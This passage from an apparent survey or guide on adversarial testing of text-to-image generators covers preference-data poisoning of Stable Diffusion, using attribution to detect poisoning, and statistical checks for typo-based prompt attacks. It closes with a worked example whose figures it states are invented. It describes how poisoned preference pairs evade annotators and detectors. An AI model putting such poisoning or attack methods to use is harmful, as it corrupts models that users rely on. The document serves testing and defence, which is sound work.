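The failure in the last row suggests a limit on which features an attacker can choose. Before the attack, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew no anime-style cats in 256 attempts. A reward model can only reinforce pictures that the generator already produces sometimes, so it had almost nothing to reinforce. Direct tuning doesn't depend on such samples and did slightly better. A tester can estimate the risk of this failure by counting how often the feature appears without an attack.

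Three annotators compared each of 120 poisoned pictures with a worse alternative. They preferred the poisoned picture in 91.7% of pairs and flagged 0.8% as abnormal. The best of six statistical detectors found 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. On ordinary prompts, the average CLIP score changed by less than 1%, so a routine quality check would probably miss the attack too. The attack requires knowledge of the image encoder in use and access to the annotation process. Duan and colleagues assume this access and didn't test the assumption on a working annotation platform.

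### Explaining influence and predicting it

The influence formula can also estimate the effect of adding an image, if its sign is reversed:

$$\Delta V \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla V(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(x_{\text{new}}).$$

In principle, an attacker could use this formula to choose poisoned images before training. But it needs the gradients and Hessian of a trained model, and the target hasn't been trained yet, so the attacker has to take them from another generator. The predictions are weak even when researchers have the right model. The formula also assumes that the weights change only slightly, whereas a successful poisoning attack changes what the generator produces for a word.

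A list of the most influential existing images also doesn't show which new images would do the most damage. A trained denoiser usually fits its training images fairly well, so their gradients tend to be small. An image whose features contradict its caption should cause a larger error and a larger gradient. This may be why adding a hundred images can redirect a concept in SDXL, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues could remove half of a large enough training set with almost no effect. Measuring influence by removal can therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable a concept is to poisoning.

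Attribution is more useful to a developer who suspects that an attack has already happened. Zheng and colleagues list detecting poisoning among its established uses, and *CopyrightShield* (2024) proposes using it to detect attacks that make diffusion models infringe copyright. If a generator draws a cow for "car", the developer could trace that picture to the training images behind it. A search for images that resemble the cow might miss Nightshade's poisoned images, because they look like cars, so the developer would need a method that measures their effect on the model. Even a perfect ranking of the original training images would miss BadReward's poisoned images, because they are in the preference data.

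## Testing whether an identified input really matters

A ranking of words, pixels or training images always puts some input first, even if no single input has a measurable effect. Before treating the top-ranked input as an attack target, a tester has to rule out other explanations for its score. The six checks below each catch a different error. Most of the examples concern words, but the checks also apply to pixels and training images.

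### Sampling error

A word can score highly by chance, because pictures from the same prompt differ from seed to seed. Suppose CLIP scores, given as a hundred times the cosine, have a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. The mean of 15 pictures then has a standard error of

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{15}} = 0.77,$$

and the difference between two such means has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.77 = 1.1$. Removing a word that does nothing will therefore often seem to change the score by a point.

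Ranking makes this worse because it selects the largest apparent effect. Suppose a prompt has ten words and none of them affects the picture. The lowest of ten random means is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the top-ranked word will seem to lower the score by about 1.2 points. (Any error in the mean of the original pictures shifts all ten drops equally, so it averages out.) In nearly one such ranking in five, the largest drop exceeds 2 points. Similarly, if an attacker chooses the best of five misspellings and none of them has any effect, the best will still seem to lower the score by about 0.9 points.

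The tester should therefore retest the chosen word on seeds that played no part in the ranking, and ignore the original score. With 72 fresh pictures per prompt, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.5. Using the same seeds for both prompts can also help. If the paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{N}},$$

which for 15 pictures and a correlation of 0.5 is 0.77 instead of 1.1. *Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters* (2024) goes further and uses one fixed noise image in every run. This removes the variation between seeds, but the result may hold only for that starting noise.

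A spread of 3 points is realistic. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, report spreads of 2.1 to 3.4 around their average scores for unaltered prompts, though they don't say how much of this comes from the seed. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from generators, gives clearer evidence. It averaged CLIP scores over 80 prompts for each of nine seeds, and for the unmodified generator these averages had standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.62. If the pictures vary independently, the standard deviation for a single picture is about 2 to 5.5 points. Removing the cartoon dog Snoopy lowered the score on Snoopy prompts by 13.6 points, which is too much for any reasonable seed variation to explain.

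Noise figures from benchmarks are a poor guide to the noise on a single prompt, because averaging over many pictures reduces the noise. In *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), LlamaGen's average CLIP score varied by only 0.02 over ten seeds. The noise also depends on the generator. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that a benchmark score based on one picture per prompt has a standard error of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein.

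With enough pictures, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, compared generators on 1,000 prompts. PixArt-Sigma's average automatic score was just over 1 point higher than SDXL's, a statistically significant lead, but PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the prompts and SDXL on 50%. Stable Diffusion 3 led SDXL by 4.5 points, yet scored higher on only about 60% of the prompts. A tester should therefore report how often an edit makes the picture fail, as well as the average fall in score.

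### Random edits of the same size

An effect that persists across new seeds may still come from changing the prompt at all, rather than from the choice of input. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, ATM had a 91.1% success rate on short prompts, only 12 points higher than random changes. With 1,000 classes, this gap is too large to be due to chance, but without the random comparison, a reader would credit the search with many failures that random changes also cause.

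The random edits have to match the attack's edits in number and kind, and both methods need the same number of attempts. ATM, for example, draws 100 edits per class. If each random edit had a 2% chance of causing a failure, 100 of them would include at least one failure 87% of the time. Comparing the best of 100 chosen edits with a single random edit would therefore greatly exaggerate the value of choosing.

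Some random edits are also too weak to be a fair comparison. Gao and colleagues' rule for typing errors has seven operations, one of which changes a letter's case. CLIP's tokenizer ignores case, so if a random control used all seven operations equally often, one edit in seven would have no effect. An attack that keeps the best of five edits would usually discard these.

Two controls can separate the effect of the chosen word from the effect of the chosen misspelling. In the first, the tester picks a word at random and searches for its most damaging misspelling, using the same search as the attack. If the attack does more damage than this control, the choice of word matters. In the second, the tester keeps the attack's word but misspells it at random. The difference in damage between the attack and this control shows how much the search for a misspelling contributes.

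The control for a protective perturbation is random noise of the same strength, as in the PhotoGuard experiment. For training images, the control is to remove the same number of images at random and retrain the model.

### Evaluators with their own blind spots

An attack that lowers a CLIP score will find images that CLIP scores badly, and some of those scores may be CLIP's mistakes. The final score should therefore come from a model whose score the attack didn't optimise. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) similarly separates the scores it uses to train generators from those it uses only for evaluation.

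Gao and colleagues used different CLIP models for the attack and the evaluation, but the evaluation model is a version of the attack model that takes larger images, so the two probably share many weaknesses. *Robustness in Both Domains* used a smaller CLIP model to score attacks on larger ones. That evaluation is somewhat more independent, but a model from outside the CLIP family would be better.

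Zhang and Wan found that invisible changes to a picture can alter the score an evaluator gives it. They added 1 to every colour value below 255 in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, then rescored them with CLIP and two methods that question a vision-language model. VQAScore uses the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt, and DSGScore breaks the prompt into separate questions. All three scores in the table are on a scale of 100.

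| Evaluator | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| DSGScore | 3.09 | 50.00 |

A one-point fall in a single picture's CLIP score is very weak evidence of a visible change. Averaging over many pictures cancels errors in the score only if some errors raise it and others lower it, and the paper doesn't report their direction.

Newer evaluators based on vision-language models are good at ranking whole generators. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned one whose ranking of 18 generators closely matched that of human experts. The order of generators with similar scores can still depend on the judge. When *MDMR-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge the same pictures instead of Gemini-3-Pro, the top three generators stayed on top, but the next three changed places.

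Agreement between automatic judges and people on single pictures matters more for testing an attack, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), five experts ranked the outputs of eight models on 200 samples. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.117 for a GPT judge, 0.083 for Gemini and 0.045 for Qwen, where 1 means perfect agreement. The Qwen figure is not distinguishable from zero. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so the correlations are low partly because the task has no clear answer. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of about 0.7 between its automatic evaluators and people on 450 pairs of pictures, with most disagreement over near-ties.

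A tester should ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether a bicycle has disappeared, instead of asking for an overall score. That question should be easier than choosing between two good pictures, though blended or half-formed objects will still be difficult. The vision-language model in *Imag-Eval* (2026) rarely agreed with people more than 70% of the time on a quality the paper calls cohesiveness. Judges can also answer the same question differently when asked again, so *Complex-Edit* (2025), an image-editing benchmark, averages 20 measurements per picture.

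Older evaluators may also fail good pictures from newer generators. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to review 227 pictures marked wrong by GenEval, a benchmark that relies on an object detector. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. In an attack study, each of those errors could count as a successful attack. The review covered only failed pictures, so it doesn't show how many bad pictures GenEval had passed.

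People should therefore judge at least a sample of the pictures, without knowing which prompt produced each one. A few ratings aren't enough. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) collected 60 ratings of each picture, real or generated, for 13 captions. Some smaller samples of these ratings favoured Stable Diffusion's pictures over the real photographs that the captions described.

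### Whether the altered prompt makes the same request

If an edit changes what the prompt asks for, the generator should produce a different picture. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues object that when Gao and colleagues' attack alters keywords such as "astronaut" and "horse", the meaning changes so much that it's unclear whether the picture should stay the same. They suggest smaller changes to less important words, such as "0" for "O" or "helloo" for "hello".

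People make typing errors, and readers usually still understand the intended word. Gao and colleagues chose their edits to imitate such errors, which the survey itself says users often make. Because people also mistype important words, a test limited to unimportant words would miss the failures that matter most to users, such as an image with no horse because one letter in "horse" was wrong.

Both sides are right about some edits. Most readers will see "rde ball" as "red ball". Gao and colleagues' sound-alike example, "read ball", is harder to judge because "read" is also a word. Changing one letter of "boat" gives "goat", and any reader would expect a goat. The number of changed characters doesn't distinguish these cases. A better test is to show the altered prompt to people who haven't seen the original and ask what picture they would expect. If nearly all of them describe the picture described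 in the original prompt, the edit is fair, even if it changes a keyword.

A misspelling that is harmless in one prompt can be part of the request in another. *Imag-Eval* inserted typing errors into prompts for pictures that contain text. If a prompt asks for a sign reading "OPNE", the generator should keep the mistake. The generators reproduced text less accurately in this test, and in 30% of the cases examined they wrote a different misspelling from the one requested.

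A tester can also use two wordings that mean the same thing instead of misspellings. *MetaLogic* (2025) does this with 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts, some of which differ only in the order of their parts, as "a cat and a dog" differs from "a dog and a cat". It generated 1,600 pictures with DALL·E 3 and FLUX, on average at most one per wording, so some of the differences within a pair may come from the random noise rather than the wording.

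### High-ranked against low-ranked inputs

A ranking is useful to an attacker only if altering a high-ranked input does more damage than altering a low-ranked one. Testers can check this by making the same kind of edit to the highest- and lowest-ranked inputs and comparing the results on fresh seeds. If the ranking was made by removing words, the edit should be a misspelling or a replacement, since removing the same words again would largely repeat the measurement that produced the ranking.

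Low-ranked words are often short, such as "a" or "on", which can distort the comparison. One wrong letter replaces the whole of "a" but only a seventh of "bicycle". The tester should compare words of similar length, and preferably the same part of speech.

If edits to the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked words do equal damage, the generator may simply be sensitive to misspelt text, and the ranking has added nothing. If edits to the lowest-ranked words do more damage, the ranking is a poor guide to this kind of edit. Low-ranked words also need testing in pairs, because words with overlapping meanings, such as "bed" and "mattress", may each rank low only because the other is still in the prompt.

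Testing every word gives stronger evidence than comparing only the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The tester can then calculate the rank correlation between the words' scores and the damage from editing them. With ten words, the correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the tester can detect only a strong relationship from one short prompt. Combining results from many prompts makes weaker relationships detectable.

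The same test works for other inputs. For a saliency map, the tester perturbs the marked region and an unmarked region of equal size by the same amount. For training images, the tester compares a model trained without the highest-ranked images with one trained without the same number of low-ranked images.

### Transfer to other generators

An edit that works on several generators is less likely to depend on a quirk of one text encoder. But an edit that changes what the prompt asks for will also change the picture on every generator, so transfer means little until people have confirmed that the edited prompt still asks for the same thing.

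If an edit fails to transfer to a second generator, the word may still matter in the original one. The second generator may have a different text encoder or recognise the misspelling. Added tokens, for example, failed to transfer between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which have different text encoders. A hosted service may also rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. DALL·E 3 does this by default, so *MetaLogic* began every prompt with an instruction not to rewrite it. If a rewrite corrects the spelling, the edit fails against the service even though it might work on the generator alone.

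The tester should therefore distinguish the word from the misspelling. If "bicycel" fails as an attack on the second generator, a new search may find another readable misspelling of "bicycle" that works there. The word would then be a target on both generators, even though the original edit didn't transfer. If a thorough search finds nothing, that is better evidence than one failed misspelling that the second generator handles the word robustly.

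Small tests can also make transfer seem to fail. If an edit causes no failures in 15 pictures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Examples chosen for display can make transfer seem more reliable than it is. Neither Gao and colleagues, who showed successful attacks on DALL·E 2, nor *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* gave a success rate for transfer, so their examples show only that transfer can happen.

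Prompts selected on one generator also make comparisons unfair. *MMDT* (2025) tested 1,000 prompts for pictures containing text on surrogate generators and kept the 500 hardest. On those 500, every generator tested except FLUX rendered the text correctly less than 30% of the time. Such a set can show that failures carry over to other generators, but it makes the surrogates look worse than equally capable generators that weren't used to select the prompts.

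### A worked verdict on an invented prompt

The results in this example are invented. The prompt is "A white pelican standing on a wooden boat in fog", and CLIP scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. The tester removes each of the ten words in turn, using 15 pictures per version, and ranks the words by how much the score drops. Removing "pelican" lowers the score by 4.1 points, "boat" by 3.0 and "fog" by 1.4. Removing any other word lowers it by no more than 1 point.

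The tester then repeats the three removals with 60 new seeds, which gives a standard error of 0.55 for each difference. The drops are now 3.4 for "pelican", 2.6 for "boat" and 0.2 for "fog". Since the original drop of 1.4 for "fog" was close to what chance would produce, the tester no longer treats "fog" as a word that matters.

For each remaining word, the attack tries five one-letter changes and keeps the most damaging one, which gives "pelocan" and "goat". As a control, the tester runs 20 searches that each start from a random word and also keep the most damaging of five changes. Three people judge whether each picture shows the original object, and 30 other people read each altered prompt and describe the picture they expect.

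| Result | "Pelican" to "pelocan" | "Boat" to "goat" |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in CLIP score, search seeds | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Fall in CLIP score, fresh seeds | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Average fall in the random control | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Object present, original prompt | 56 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Object present, altered prompt | 27 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Readers who expect the original object | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Both edits have a far larger effect than the random control, and people confirm that the objects disappear. But the "goat" edit makes the prompt describe a different picture, so the tester rejects it.

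To test the ranking, the tester misspells "pelican" and two low-ranked words of similar length in five random ways each, without selecting the misspellings that lower the score most. The score falls by an average of 2.8 for "pelican", 0.4 for "standing" and 0.5 for "wooden". Misspelling both low-ranked words together lowers it by 0.8, so there is no sign that the effect of misspelling one was masked by leaving the other intact.

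On a second generator, which uses T5, "pelocan" reduces the number of pictures with a pelican only from 58 of 60 to 55, a difference that chance could easily produce. A new search on that generator finds another misspelling, which 27 of 30 readers understand. That misspelling reduces the number to 44 on fresh seeds.

A typo in "pelican" that nearly everyone can still read raises the first generator's failure rate from 7% to 55%, so the word is a real attack target there. It is a weaker target on the second generator, where the failure rate rises from 3% to 27%. "Fog" has no measurable effect, and the tester can't judge "boat" without finding a misspelling that people still read as "boat".
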